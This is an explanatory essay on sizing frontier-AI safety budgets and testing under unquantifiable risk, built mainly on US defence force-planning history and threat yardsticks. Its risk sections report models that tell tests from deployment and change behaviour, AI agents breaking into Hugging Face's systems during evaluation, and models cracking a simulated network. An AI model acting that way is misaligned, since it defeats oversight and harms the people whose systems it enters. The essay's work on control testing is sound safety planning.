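# Sizing safety spending and testing requirements when the risks are unspecified

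## Risk, uncertainty and what it means to size a requirement

A company that develops advanced AI models has to set its safety budget and test plan before the year begins. It must decide how many people will work on safety, how much computing power they will get, and how many weeks of testing each new model will go through before release. It has to make these decisions without knowing which failure will matter. Criminals might use a model to break into computer networks, a model might ignore its operators' instructions, or something might go wrong that nobody at the company has thought of.

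That figure is a requirement, meaning a stated minimum of money, people, computing power or testing that a plan must provide. Sizing means deciding how large the requirement should be. It requires a yardstick, which is the threat, scenario, class of attacker or ratio that the requirement has to match. If a town builds its flood wall to hold back the highest water of the past century, that flood is the yardstick and the height of the wall is the requirement. American defence planners have argued for decades about whether to size their forces for two and a half wars, one and a half, or two medium-sized ones. In *Rethinking Defense Planning*, the RAND researcher Paul Davis (2007) calls this question important, but he thinks it a serious error to treat it as anything more than one part of strategy.

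Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes frontier AI as general-purpose systems that can perform a wide range of tasks. This breadth is a large part of the sizing problem, because a frontier developer, unlike a kettle maker, cannot list most of what people will do with the product. Developers build these models by running a learning procedure over huge amounts of data. Training compute is the total calculation this takes, and it is a rough guide to how costly and capable a model will be. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Developers and some government institutes run evaluations before release.

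### Known odds, unknown odds and undescribed dangers

The difficulty of sizing a requirement depends on what the planner knows about the danger. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight drew the distinction that most later discussion relies on. He used "risk" for cases where people can measure the probabilities and "uncertainty" for cases where they cannot. In his account, the difference depends on whether anyone can group the case with similar ones and see how often each outcome occurred.

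Knight's example of known odds is champagne. Producers can't tell which bottles will burst, but the proportion that do is practically constant. The loss is therefore a fixed cost of the business, like wages, and customers pay for it in the price. Fire insurance does the same for people who own too few buildings to have a steady rate of fires. The insurer pools thousands of owners, so each pays a regular charge instead of facing an uncertain loss.

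A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his works does not know the odds that the new capacity will stand idle. He can describe that danger, but he has no record of similar cases, because no other case closely matches his factory, his market and the moment. Knight insists that the manufacturer will form an estimate anyway. The manufacturer may even estimate how far to trust his own estimate. The result looks just like a probability, a fraction between zero and one, but he has no set of similar cases to derive it from.

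Some dangers are beyond even this, because nobody has described them yet. In *Investing in the Unknown and Unknowable*, the economist Richard Zeckhauser (2010) adds a third category, "ignorance", to Knight's two. In this condition, people do not know the possible outcomes, let alone their probabilities. One of his examples is AIDS. He writes that when the disease had killed 31 people in the United States, no one would have predicted a worldwide epidemic with tens of millions of deaths. A hospital that set its budget a couple of years earlier could not have included the disease at all. Knight also mentioned such events, in a single sentence on occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgement.

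The boundary between unknown odds and an undescribed danger depends partly on how specific the description is. "A new infectious disease" would have been on any epidemiologist's list in 1980. A virus that could spread through donated blood for years before the donor showed symptoms was probably on very few, and the hospital needed that detail to know what to buy. A planner can nearly always claim to have foreseen a danger by describing it loosely enough. A description is useful for sizing only if it is specific enough to show which measures would help.

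Knight also warned against treating his categories as sealed boxes. He saw "all gradations" between a well-grouped insurance risk and a wholly unique judgement, and he doubted that either pure extreme ever occurs in practice. The three cases are better read as regions of a scale, and a danger can move along that scale as people study it. Davis uses the term "deep uncertainty" for situations where neither the rules of the game nor the odds are known, which covers much of the far end. An unspecified risk is a danger anywhere outside the region of known odds: people do not know its form, its source or its probability well enough to calculate an expected loss. ("Risk" in that phrase has its loose everyday meaning, not Knight's narrow one.)

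### Why expected loss does not give an amount

The usual way to size a precaution is to work out the expected loss, which is the probability of each harmful outcome multiplied by the harm it would do, added up over all the outcomes:

expected loss = (p₁ × h₁) + (p₂ × h₂) + …

Sizing spending by expected loss works well when the odds are known. Suppose a champagne house fills 100,000 bottles a year, 2% of them burst, and each burst bottle costs $20 to replace. The expected loss is $40,000 a year. Stronger glass that halved the breakage would save $20,000 a year, so the house should pay at most that much a year for it.

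Safety engineering uses the same idea. Ziosi and colleagues note that the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm. In the standard procedure they set out, an organisation first identifies the dangers, then analyses how likely and how serious they are, decides which ones it can accept, and reduces the rest. A developer with a budget deadline has to commit money to the last step before the earlier ones are finished. For frontier AI, those earlier steps may stay unfinished for some time because, according to Ziosi and colleagues, the field notably lacks a stable scientific consensus.

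A developer can still calculate an expected loss when the odds are unknown, but the result does little to settle how much to spend. Suppose two members of its staff agree that a certain failure would do $10 billion of harm, but one puts the chance of it next year at 1 in 100 and the other at 1 in 10,000. Their expected losses are $100 million and $1 million. If no record of similar cases exists, neither can show the other to be wrong, and a budget based on expected loss depends on whose estimate the developer uses.

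Even when a probability can't be measured, acting on the best guess seems right for a single person betting his own money. Knight himself says that when a person faces one isolated decision, it makes no difference to conduct whether the probability is measurable. Someone who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls has to bet as if the chances were even. A best guess is less helpful to an organisation, whose budget has to satisfy people with different guesses. The urn is also an easier case, because the bettor has at least some reason to start from one half, while a developer has no comparable reason to start from 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 10,000. Some decision rules work with weaker inputs than a single probability, but they are no longer simple calculations of expected loss.

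When dangers are undescribed, the planner has no probability to enter in the formula and no harm to multiply it by. He also cannot say how much a dollar of precaution would achieve, because that depends on what the danger is. Zeckhauser concludes that there is no sensible way to assign probabilities to possibilities that nobody has identified. The planner can add a lump sum for "everything else", and often should, but he has to set its size by judgement.

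### Why "as much as possible" does not give one either

If calculation fails, requiring as much safety as possible does not settle how much to require, because every requirement takes money, staff time or computing power, and somebody must decide how much is too much. A developer that put all its staff and computing power into safety would have none left to build new models. Precautions also compete with one another, since specialists who spend a month testing whether a model can attack computer networks cannot spend that month testing for biological weapons risks. Testing could also continue indefinitely, because a developer can always repeat a test.

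Davis includes the economic limit in his definition of capabilities-based planning, which means preparing for a wide range of challenges instead of one predicted enemy, "within an economic framework that necessitates choice". Zeckhauser argues, more provocatively, that an engineer in an unknowable world is building bridges too strong if they never fall down.

In the bridge remark, Zeckhauser is advising investors, who can lose on one venture and recover on the next. His reasoning is much weaker for a loss from which there is no recovery, and Knight made the same kind of exception for decisions that stake a person's whole fortune or life. A danger of that size may well justify a requirement that looks extravagant in most years, but the planner still cannot tell from this whether the requirement should be twice the present budget or twenty times it.

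### Where the main frontier AI risks lie

As of late 2026, three of the most discussed dangers from frontier AI fall at different points on this scale, but none is yet as predictable as the bursting of champagne bottles.

Researchers have partly measured cyber misuse by giving models a simulated network to attack and counting how often they succeed. This produces real frequencies, of the kind Knight's insurer would recognise. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built one such network, called Zero Energy, and deliberately planted no route into it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, made by the American developer OpenAI, broke in on every completed run, including all 12 attempts by GPT-6.2 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

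These figures are success rates in a simulation, but setting a budget requires the probability of harm outside it. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and put no human defenders on the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, as *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) points out. Some of these gaps make the result look more alarming than it would under real conditions, and the last may make it look less so. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so on its first try. So even in the best-measured field, a requirement based on this network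 would have been out of date within the year.

Biological misuse is less well measured, because testers cannot stage a real attempt to make a weapon and must rely on stand-ins such as questions about laboratory work. ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026 that models had outperformed 94% of experts on one stand-in, troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. This result does not show how much models would help a novice make a real weapon. The International AI Safety Report (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, records that several companies strengthened their safeguards in 2025 after pre-release tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Being unable to rule out a risk is a sensible reason for caution, but it does not give a planner a probability for calculating expected harm.

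Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or reverse. It is the least measured risk, because there are few real incidents to count and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. The International AI Safety Report notes that some models can already tell an evaluation from real deployment and change their behaviour accordingly. If so, passing a test is weaker evidence of safety for an AI system than for a bottle or a bridge.

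In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating the agents. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), found that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together outside the laboratory. The danger is now less theoretical, but the incident does not give a rate for severe loss of control, and the panel does not predict one. Nor does the panel take the uncertainty as a sign that such systems will stay controllable. That seems the right approach for anyone setting a budget, because an unmeasured probability should not be assumed to be small. The panel also leaves open whether today's safeguards will work against agents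 that can understand and plan around them, so part of this danger may still be undescribed.

### The order of the task

A planner who cannot calculate an expected loss can still make the decisions in a workable order. The first is what to measure the amount against, because an amount means nothing without a comparison. The planner then has to check the argument that the threat deserves a response, and decide how much evidence is enough to act on. The next decision is how much money, staff or computing power to commit. Decision rules that don't require exact probabilities, estimates of what a whole country should spend, and figures on what AI developers have actually devoted to safety can help here. The amount of testing needs separate treatment, because statistical methods can show how many tests it takes to find a specified failure but help much less with failures nobody has identified.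 Finally, someone has to write the amounts into rules that state who must comply, when, and who does the testing.

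## Choosing what to size against: a named threat, a worst case or a range of capabilities

For four decades, American planners sized their forces mainly for a war with Soviet armies in central Europe. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, they spent the next ten years trying to size them against a named opponent, then a standard pair of wars, and finally a broad range of missions with no fixed enemy. They argued about each approach in public and with figures, so we can trace how it became a number of divisions or ships.

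### A named opponent: Aspin's Iraq

General Colin Powell, the country's most senior military officer, already had a plan called the Base Force. He presented it as the smallest force that could carry out the military's missions at acceptable risk. According to Troxell (1997), in *Force Planning in an Era of Uncertainty*, a small office on the Joint Staff drew it up with little analysis, and the numbers depended largely on expected budgets. Powell could hardly size the force against a particular enemy; in April 1991 he said that he was down to Castro and Kim Il Sung.

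Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, dismissed the Pentagon's approach as "defense by subtraction". In early 1992 he proposed instead to start from the opponent and build up forces from there. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Base Force Meets Option C* (1992) describes his method. He first listed six situations in which Americans might want military forces, including regional aggression, terrorism, peacekeeping and help for civilians. Regional aggression determined most of the total, and to measure it he took a unit of threat from the Congressional Budget Office, which had scored other countries' forces against those of Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War.

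*Blainey And The Bottom-Up Review* (Nicholson, 1994) reproduces scores for countries' land forces, with Iraq's pre-war army set at 1.0. China scored 1.2, North Korea and Syria 0.6 each, Libya 0.3 and Iran 0.15. The scores came from counts of tanks, armoured carriers and artillery, adjusted slightly for quality.

Aspin then used the Gulf War, which the Americans called Desert Storm, to estimate how much American force it takes to beat one Iraq. His "Desert Storm Equivalent" had six heavy divisions, a light division that could arrive by air, a Marine division with another brigade at sea, 24 Air Force fighter squadrons, 70 heavy bombers and up to four aircraft carrier groups. He left out units that had gone to the Gulf but in his view had not affected the result, including two carriers.

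The rest is proportion and addition. As Nicholson explains the method, an opponent rated 0.6 calls for 0.6 of a Desert Storm Equivalent, which works out at about 14 fighter squadrons and between three and four heavy divisions. Aspin's preferred total, Option C, covered one Desert Storm Equivalent, a Korea-sized contingency, a smaller one the size of the 1989 invasion of Panama, humanitarian missions, transport, and enough units at home to relieve those overseas. Mehuron (1992), in *The Chart Page*, set the result beside the Base Force:

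| | Actual force, 1991 | Base Force, planned for 1997 | Option C, planned for 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Army divisions | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Reserve Army divisions | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Active Air Force fighter wings | 22 | 15 | 10 |
| Navy ships | 528 | 450 | 340 |
| Aircraft carriers | 15 | 13 | 12 |

Aspin's main argument for the method was political. He thought taxpayers would resist paying for forces unless they could see which threats those forces were meant to deal with. A named threat also lets critics check the calculation, and General Merrill McPeak, the head of the Air Force, did so at once. He counted 33 American fighter squadrons in the Gulf and the equivalent of 24 more from allies, for a total of 57, more than twice the 24 in Aspin's package, which he called "Desert Drizzle". Aspin replied that the Pentagon's own classified scenarios showed that his force could do the job. The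 war can't settle the disagreement, because the number of squadrons present doesn't show how many were needed.

A more serious weakness is that Aspin based his exchange rate on a single victory, won in unusually good conditions. Nicholson, then an army major, notes that open desert gave the Iraqis nowhere to hide, Saudi ports and airfields were excellent, the Americans still had ammunition stocks built up for a Soviet war, and much of the Iraqi army chose not to fight. The coalition also had five months to assemble before the fighting began. Aspin conceded that his scores ignored training, morale and leadership, but he did not add a margin for them. The analyst Dov Zakheim told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that the situation in the Gulf was likely to prove unique. If so, 0.6 of Desert Storm might be far too little for the mountains of Korea.

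The yardstick also left more room for judgement than one would expect from the arithmetic. When Powell defended the Base Force in the Senate, he too added up a Desert Storm Equivalent, the forces stationed in Korea and Europe, and some reserve at home to reach its total. Two people used the same unit but reached 9 and 12 active divisions because they disagreed about what else to count.

### Two wars against nobody in particular

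Aspin became defence secretary in 1993 and ordered a review of the whole military. *Report on the Bottom-Up Review* (Aspin, 1993) sets the central requirement of being able to fight and win, alongside allies, two major regional conflicts that occur nearly simultaneously. According to the report, this would deter a second aggressor from attacking while American forces are busy with the first. A force big enough for two ordinary wars would also be a hedge against one opponent who turns out stronger than expected.

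The department estimated the forces it needed by building a package for one war and combining packages. According to Nicholson, it compared four options. Winning one war required eight active Army divisions and eight carrier groups. Winning one while holding a second enemy in place required ten of each. Winning both wars required ten divisions, 15 better-prepared reserve brigades and 12 carriers, one of them in reserve. Winning both with forces left over for a smaller operation required 12 divisions. The department chose the third option. By 1996 its standard package for one war included five Army divisions, four or five carrier groups and up to 100 bombers, according to Troxell, and planners assumed that the second war would start about 45 days after the first.

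Officially, these were not plans for war with any particular enemy. The department used two scenarios, in the Persian Gulf region and Korea, but Troxell describes them as illustrations for roughly measuring the force. A generic standard remains usable after a particular enemy is gone, and it gives a plain rule for deciding whether the force is big enough. Troxell also points to 1994, when the United States was reinforcing South Korea during a crisis over the North's nuclear programme and had to send troops to Kuwait to deter Iraq as well. The 1997 Quadrennial Defense Review, the next full review, kept the standard.

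Davis (2002) writes in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* that planners quickly read the two generic conflicts as wars with Iraq and North Korea, despite cautions in the review. Because the real countries were too weak to justify the force, the scenarios assumed larger Iraqi and North Korean armies than seemed likely to exist. Critics took this as evidence that planners invent threats to keep forces they already have. Powell had suggested generic scenarios in 1990, labelled only East and West, but Aspin rejected them as too abstract.

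The number of wars is also much less well grounded than the number of divisions per war. Caspar Weinberger, defence secretary for most of the 1980s, had refused to name any number because he thought such counts mechanistic, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. GAO, Congress's audit agency, examined the 1993 review but did not assess why the department had settled on two. The budget had already constrained that choice. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Legacy of the Bottom-Up Review* (2003) reports that Aspin announced a large budget cut in March 1993, before anyone had worked out what force the remaining money would pay for. In early 1995 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the chosen force was underfunded by about $47 billion over the planning period, which strengthened the case that preparing for a second war cost too much.

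### One hard case to cover the rest

Metz (2001), in *Revising the Two MTW Force Shaping Paradigm*, notes that planners admitted two large wars at once were unlikely but believed that a military able to manage them could manage everything else too. A planner who uses a bounding threat like this sizes for one very demanding case and assumes that easier ones are covered. Davis traces the use of bounding threats in the Pentagon to Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in 1961.

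Davis calls the method a trick that worked reasonably well for many years. It worked because the Soviet Union threatened the United States on land, at sea, in the air and in space, all over the world, so a force that could meet that threat had to include a lot of nearly everything. Even the biggest case covers the others only if it is at least as demanding as they are in every respect that matters.

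Davis's comparison of different enemies shows how the condition stopped holding. He rates them on nine features, including the size of their forces, how much warning they give, how predictable they are, and how strong their motives are for using weapons of mass destruction. The Soviet Union has by far the largest and most capable forces. Terrorist groups have tiny ones, but Davis rates them worse on nearly every other feature. An army large enough to stop Soviet tanks could still have no good way of finding a few dozen people in a cave.

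Peacekeeping exposed the same error on a smaller scale. One of Aspin's 1992 studies had left it out of force sizing because it would require only a few thousand troops. Two years later, Nicholson counted 20,000 American soldiers deployed in 60 countries on any given day, beyond those permanently stationed abroad, many of them on peace operations. Each mission was easy compared with a major war, but the missions lasted for years and occupied units that planners had assigned to the wars.

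Davis also objects that a single scenario fixes too much in advance. It specifies the enemy, the days of warning and the units on each side, and after a few years planners treat these guesses as facts. He accepts that people need concrete cases, because they think harder about a war that seems real, but he opposes relying on one or two of them and never changing the assumptions.

### A range of missions within a budget

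Davis's alternative is capabilities-based planning. He starts with a long list of possible conflicts, named but not described, whose only purpose is to widen the planners' view. His example has 15, including a North Korean invasion of the South, a Russian threat to the Baltic states and an American attack on drug lords.

He uses the list to pick a few missions that would be both important and difficult in many of the conflicts, such as halting an invasion quickly or destroying mobile missile launchers. He doesn't try to cover everything, because the Air Force will maintain its ability to win control of the air without prompting, and the defence secretary can concentrate on what the services would otherwise neglect.

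Each mission then gets a measure of success, and analysts test it under many different assumptions. For halting an invasion, Davis uses the distance the invading army travels before air and missile attacks alone stop it, with a goal of under 100 km. His analysts varied five things:

- The army advances at 35 or 70 km a day.
- The defenders must destroy 1,000 or 3,000 armoured vehicles to stop it.
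- Enemy air defences keep them from attacking for one day or five.
- They have 100 or 200 aircraft, or the equivalent in missiles, on the first day.
- Each of these destroys four or eight vehicles a day.

That makes 32 cases, and the defenders meet the goal only when several conditions are favourable together. Simple multiplication shows one reason. With a five-day delay, even the slower army has gone 175 km before the defenders can attack it, and extra aircraft cannot undo that. A planner who had looked only at a case with a one-day delay might have bought more aircraft when the money should have gone on dealing with air defences faster. Davis's later survey for RAND, the research institute where he worked, puts the general point in terms of two strategies that both succeed in the standard case, one of which also succeeds across a much wider range of conditions. (Robust decision making,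 which RAND researchers developed from the same idea, helps in choosing an amount.)

In the last step, Davis compares purchases within a budget. He scores each option out of ten on its value in two classes of conflict, on managing the force, and on reassuring allies and deterring enemies. He weights the scores, adds them and divides by cost. In his invented example, a package of small bombs raises the overall score from 5.0 to 6.2 for $50 million. It ranks far above a communications and surveillance package that raises the score to 7.0 but costs $2 billion.

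Davis's scorecard divides the whole score, including the five points that the existing force already has, by the cost of the addition. A purchase that did nothing and cost $50 million would therefore have a ratio of 100 and rank second. Anyone copying the scorecard would do better to divide only the improvement by the cost. In his example, this doesn't change the order, but the second and third options are almost tied.

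Even with that repair, the method can rank purchases but cannot produce a total, as Davis openly acknowledges. In his account, the overall budget ends up below what defence planners want and above what their rivals for public money want, and it moves with a broadly shared sense of how dangerous the world is. He treats a requirement as a decision, not something analysts can deduce from intelligence reports. That seems right, but it makes this yardstick less useful than Aspin's to a planner who has to defend a figure. Troxell similarly complains that Congress has to take the planners' military judgement on trust.

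Donald Rumsfeld adopted capabilities-based planning across the US Defense Department in 2001. By 2009, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Threats or Capabilities?* (2009), his successor Robert Gates had largely gone back to planning for specific, current dangers. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had turned opinion against Rumsfeld's approach, because critics thought the Pentagon was buying advanced fighters for imaginary wars while soldiers went short in real ones. The magazine, which belongs to an association that supports the Air Force, defended capabilities-based planning. It pointed out that nobody mentioned Iraq at Dick Cheney's confirmation hearing as defence secretary in March 1989. When war with Iraq came, he relied on stealth aircraft from a programme that a predecessor had started in the 1970s without that war in mind.

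This is a good example of a broad capability proving useful. The magazine's other evidence is weaker. It blames threat-based planning for a list of surprises that includes the Iraqi insurgency and the revival of the Taliban, but both came after Rumsfeld had switched to capabilities-based planning, which did not prevent them either.

Threat-based and capabilities-based planning overlap. Troxell calls the choice between them false, because planners can only judge a force by imagining something it has to do. Davis agrees that capabilities-based planning must pay close attention to threats. The Congressional Research Service's *Quadrennial Defense Review 2010* describes a gradual move over four official reviews away from planning for wars like the Gulf War. In practice, planners have to decide how many cases to test and how far to vary them.

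### Design basis threats and reasonable worst cases

Civil authorities use versions of the same standards. Nuclear regulators size guards and barriers against a design basis threat, a written description of the attackers a site must be able to defeat, including their number, weapons and vehicles, and whether an insider is helping them. The site's operator designs its defences to stop that group, and in the United States mock attackers test them. The government takes responsibility for anything stronger, such as an attack by another state. The operator therefore knows how much protection it must provide, which it would not know if it were only required to be "secure".

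Someone has to decide which attackers an operator must defend against and which are the government's responsibility, and the cost of stopping them can influence that decision. In *Nuclear Power Plants*, the Government Accountability Office (2006) examined how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had strengthened its design basis threat after the attacks of September 2001. Commission staff had removed some weapons from a draft after the industry objected. The auditors thought this created at least the appearance that the industry had influenced the threat assessment. Regulators can fairly consider what plants can afford when they set a requirement, but this isn't evidence about what attackers will bring.

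The British government keeps a list of national dangers and writes a reasonable worst-case scenario for each, meaning the worst version that officials consider plausible, excluding extreme and highly unlikely ones. Officials estimate how likely each scenario is and how much harm it would do, and public bodies then plan to cope with it. In the public version of the 2017 list, officials estimated that a flu pandemic could cause up to 750,000 deaths, but that an outbreak of a new infectious disease would cause only about 100. Covid-19, a new infectious disease, later killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

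The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The flu scenario used for planning assumed enough deaths to cover Covid-19. But because it was about flu, officials thought mostly about coping with a disease they could not stop, and far less about mass testing, contact tracing and isolation, which matter more for a new virus with no vaccine. The inquiry recommended that governments stop relying on a single worst case for each risk and assess a wider range of scenarios, including several emergencies at once. Davis had made much the same argument about defence two decades earlier.

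### Attackers ranked by budget and staff

AI developers have borrowed the design basis threat for one part of their work, protecting model weights. These are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, sort possible thieves into five classes by what they can spend on one operation:

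| Class | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | One security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | A hundred specialists with a state's resources | A year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | A thousand specialists with a leading state's resources | Years | Up to $1 billion |

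Each of the five security levels matches a class of attacker, so a developer at level three can probably stop a class-three attacker. The RAND report lists the measures each level requires. A company can therefore decide which class it needs to stop, look up the measures and work out what they cost, without predicting who will attack. Choosing the class is the hard judgement, and it depends on how much damage a stolen model could do.

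Google DeepMind used the levels in the February 2025 version of its safety framework, recommending higher ones for more dangerous models. An early 2025 draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI set RAND's third level as the goal, but the final text of July 2025 lets developers define which attackers they intend to stop, as long as these include outside groups and insiders.

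These classes will soon be outdated because they depend on skilled work requiring skilled people. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network without a human specialist directing each step. If a lone professional with $10,000 can rent help of that quality, he may be able to attack as effectively as a class-three team. A developer that sized its security against the 2024 budgets would then face stronger attackers than it planned for. The classes need regular retesting against what attackers can currently do with a given budget.

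### A yardstick for loss of control

Ranking threats by money would be of little use for loss of control, which involves no attacker whose budget or staff a developer could measure. The AI system works with whatever computing power, tools and permissions the developer has given it. It may run as one copy or hundreds, and may already be inside the defences.

Developers should check whether their controls would have stopped the Hugging Face break-in of 2026, the one real case it gives them. But sizing everything to that incident would repeat Aspin's mistake with the Gulf War, because the next system may be more capable or better at hiding what it is doing. Davis's approach looks more promising. A developer could set a few tasks, such as detecting an agent that leaves its assigned work and shutting it down within minutes, and then vary the agent's skill, its access, the number of copies and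 whether it can tell it is being watched. The results would show where the controls fail and which improvement to buy first, but the developer would still have to choose how much to spend in total.

| Yardstick | Information needed | Typical error | Could it serve for loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named threat | A measured opponent and a past contest to set the exchange rate | Treating one contest as typical | Only as a minimum check against known incidents |
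| Generic contingency | A standard event and how many to handle at once | Choosing the number to fit the budget, or quietly bringing back a named enemy | Partly, for example two serious incidents at once, but nobody has an agreed standard incident |
| Bounding threat | One case at least as demanding as the rest in every important respect | Assuming that the biggest case covers different ones | Poorly, since nobody can show that one case covers the others |
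| Range of capabilities | Many scenarios, measures of success, and costs | Leaving the total to judgement that outsiders can't check | Yes, for finding weak controls and ranking improvements, but not for setting the total |
| Design basis threat | The attackers' numbers, equipment and inside help | Drawing the line at what the operator can afford | Partly, if the description covers the system's skills and access instead |
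| Reasonable worst case | The worst plausible version of each danger | Preparing for one version and meeting another | As one scenario among several |
| Attacker classes | The attacker's money, staff and time | Going out of date as AI makes skilled work cheaper | No, though it still applies to people who steal the model |

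## Judging an argument that rests on a vague threat: the dispute in defence planning

A planner who prepares for a wide range of challenges still has to persuade someone to fund those preparations. In the 1990s, American officials often relied on vague threat assessments, which are claims of danger that leave out who or what would cause the harm, how it would happen, and how likely it is. When the defence secretary, William Cohen, presented the Quadrennial Defense Review in May 1997, he warned of new threats that were "harder to define and more difficult to track". He wanted to keep the defence budget at about $250 billion a year, 77% of its 1991 level.

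Conetta and Knight (1998), analysts at a research group that favoured lower military spending, the Project on Defense Alternatives, thought this reasoning could justify almost any budget. In *Dueling with Uncertainty*, they called the people who used it "uncertainty hawks". A similar dispute has since begun over safety rules for frontier AI, but in defence we can compare both sides' claims with more than 25 years of later events.

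### The case for planning on uncertainty

James Winnefeld made the boldest version of the case in RAND's *The Post-Cold War Force-Sizing Debate* (1992). Planners normally have to explain how current events could lead to the war they are preparing for, a requirement Winnefeld called the "tyranny of scenario plausibility". As Conetta and Knight quote him, he wanted planners to also consider wars with no believable path from current events.

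This is less strange than it sounds, because people find a story plausible when it fits what they already expect, which surprises don't. Anyone who predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Union would dissolve itself within three years would have struggled to explain how it would happen. Ships and aircraft also take a decade or more to develop, so some will be used in wars whose origins nobody could have described when the work began.

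Paul Davis was more worried about planners who fix their assumptions too early. In *Strategic Appraisal 1997*, Davis, David Gompert and Richard Kugler (1997) ask what would happen to the defence budget if the North Korean threat vanished. They are sure that the United States should not then disband half its forces, and they want planners to base the budget from the start on the reasons for keeping those forces.

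They also simulated an Iraqi attack on Kuwait and Saudi Arabia under about 100,000 combinations of conditions. In one group of cases, Iraq had mined the Strait of Hormuz and threatened the Saudi ports. Unless the Americans began to deploy about a week before the war, they had to spend the first days securing ports and clearing mines, and the Iraqi army gained nearly a week. The simulations revealed this problem without assuming an implausible enemy. Davis and his colleagues think it is usually more useful to vary the conditions of one or two conflicts than to make a long list of conflicts with fixed details.

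They accept that flexibility needs a limit, because a call for unlimited adaptiveness would justify unlimited spending. Davis (2012), a later review of RAND's methods, asks analysts to identify both reasonable hedges against being wrong and signals that should make planners change course. Davis thinks these hedges are worth more than the final fine-tuning for the expected case.

### Possibility in place of probability

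Conetta and Knight object first that uncertainty hawks take any possible danger seriously and stop asking how likely it is. Davis may have been right to say in 1994 that Americans did not even know who or what would be their most serious future threat, but people can be unsure which threat is the largest even when all of them are small. By Conetta and Knight's count, the United States spent two-thirds as much on defence as its potential enemies in 1986, and 76% more than they did in 1995.

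The planners behind the 1997 review did make one argument from probability. They used a set of unnamed "wild card" scenarios to help define requirements. Each was improbable, they conceded, but the chance that one or more would occur was better than even. The arithmetic is easy to reproduce. Suppose there are ten independent scenarios, each with a 7% chance of happening during the planning period:

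chance that at least one occurs = 1 − 0.93¹⁰ = 52%

As Conetta and Knight point out, planners have to hedge against every scenario to be ready for the one that happens, since nobody knows which it will be. Any preparation that suits only one scenario still has a 7% chance of being useful. Planners can also push the chance that at least one scenario happens above 50% just by lengthening the list, because 69 independent scenarios at 1% each are enough. This combined chance is lower if the scenarios share a cause. If ten scenarios at 7% each all depended on the same government collapsing, the chance that at least one happens might be little more than 7%.

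The cost depends on how far one capability serves several scenarios. Suppose that preparing for any one of the ten costs $5 billion a year. A share *s* of that money buys things that would help in all ten, such as transport aircraft, and the rest helps in only one. The planner pays for the common part once and for the specialised parts ten times:

total cost = $5 billion × [*s* + 10 × (1 − *s*)]

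| Share of the preparation useful in all ten | Yearly cost of covering all ten |
|---|---|
| None | $50 billion |
| 50% | $27.5 billion |
| 80% | $14 billion |
| 90% | $9.5 billion |
| All | $5 billion |

The country has a 52% chance of using what it buys, whether it pays $5 billion a year for equipment that suits every scenario or $50 billion a year for different equipment for each one. The wild-card argument can therefore support buying transport aircraft but be a poor reason to buy ten kinds of specialised equipment. The argument is incomplete until planners estimate how much the scenarios' needs overlap, which they can do without predicting which war will come. They also need to allow for scenarios that coincide, since an aircraft can't be in two places at once. In the example, there is about a 15% chance that two or more scenarios occur during the period.

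### Detailed stories and stacked assumptions

Conetta and Knight's second objection is that a detailed war scenario can seem more likely than it is. Each step may seem likely once the reader has accepted the one before, but every added step lowers the chance of the whole sequence. If each of five steps has a 70% chance of following the last, the chance of all five happening is only 17%. The cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini called this misjudgment the "Othello effect", after the chain of plausible but false suppositions that leads Othello to murder his wife. Scenario writers also leave out the ways the crisis could end peacefully.

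There is good experimental evidence for this. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be broken off in the same year. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, even though both events together can't be more likely than one of them.

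This is a fair criticism of detailed scenarios, including those that name an enemy, as Conetta and Knight preferred. A vague threat assessment has the opposite fault, because it contains no steps whose probabilities could be multiplied.

Cautious assumptions can also pile up inside a calculation where political leaders don't see them. *The Development of America's post-Cold War Military Posture* (Conetta, 1996) gives the example of cargo ships carrying an army to the Gulf. The country needs far fewer ships if each has time to make two trips instead of one, and a few days' difference in the assumed speed of an Iraqi advance can decide whether there is time. Suppose that analysts make five independent assumptions that each seem prudent, and that each has a 1 in 5 chance of conditions turning out as bad as assumed. The chance that all five turn out that bad is 1 in 3,125.

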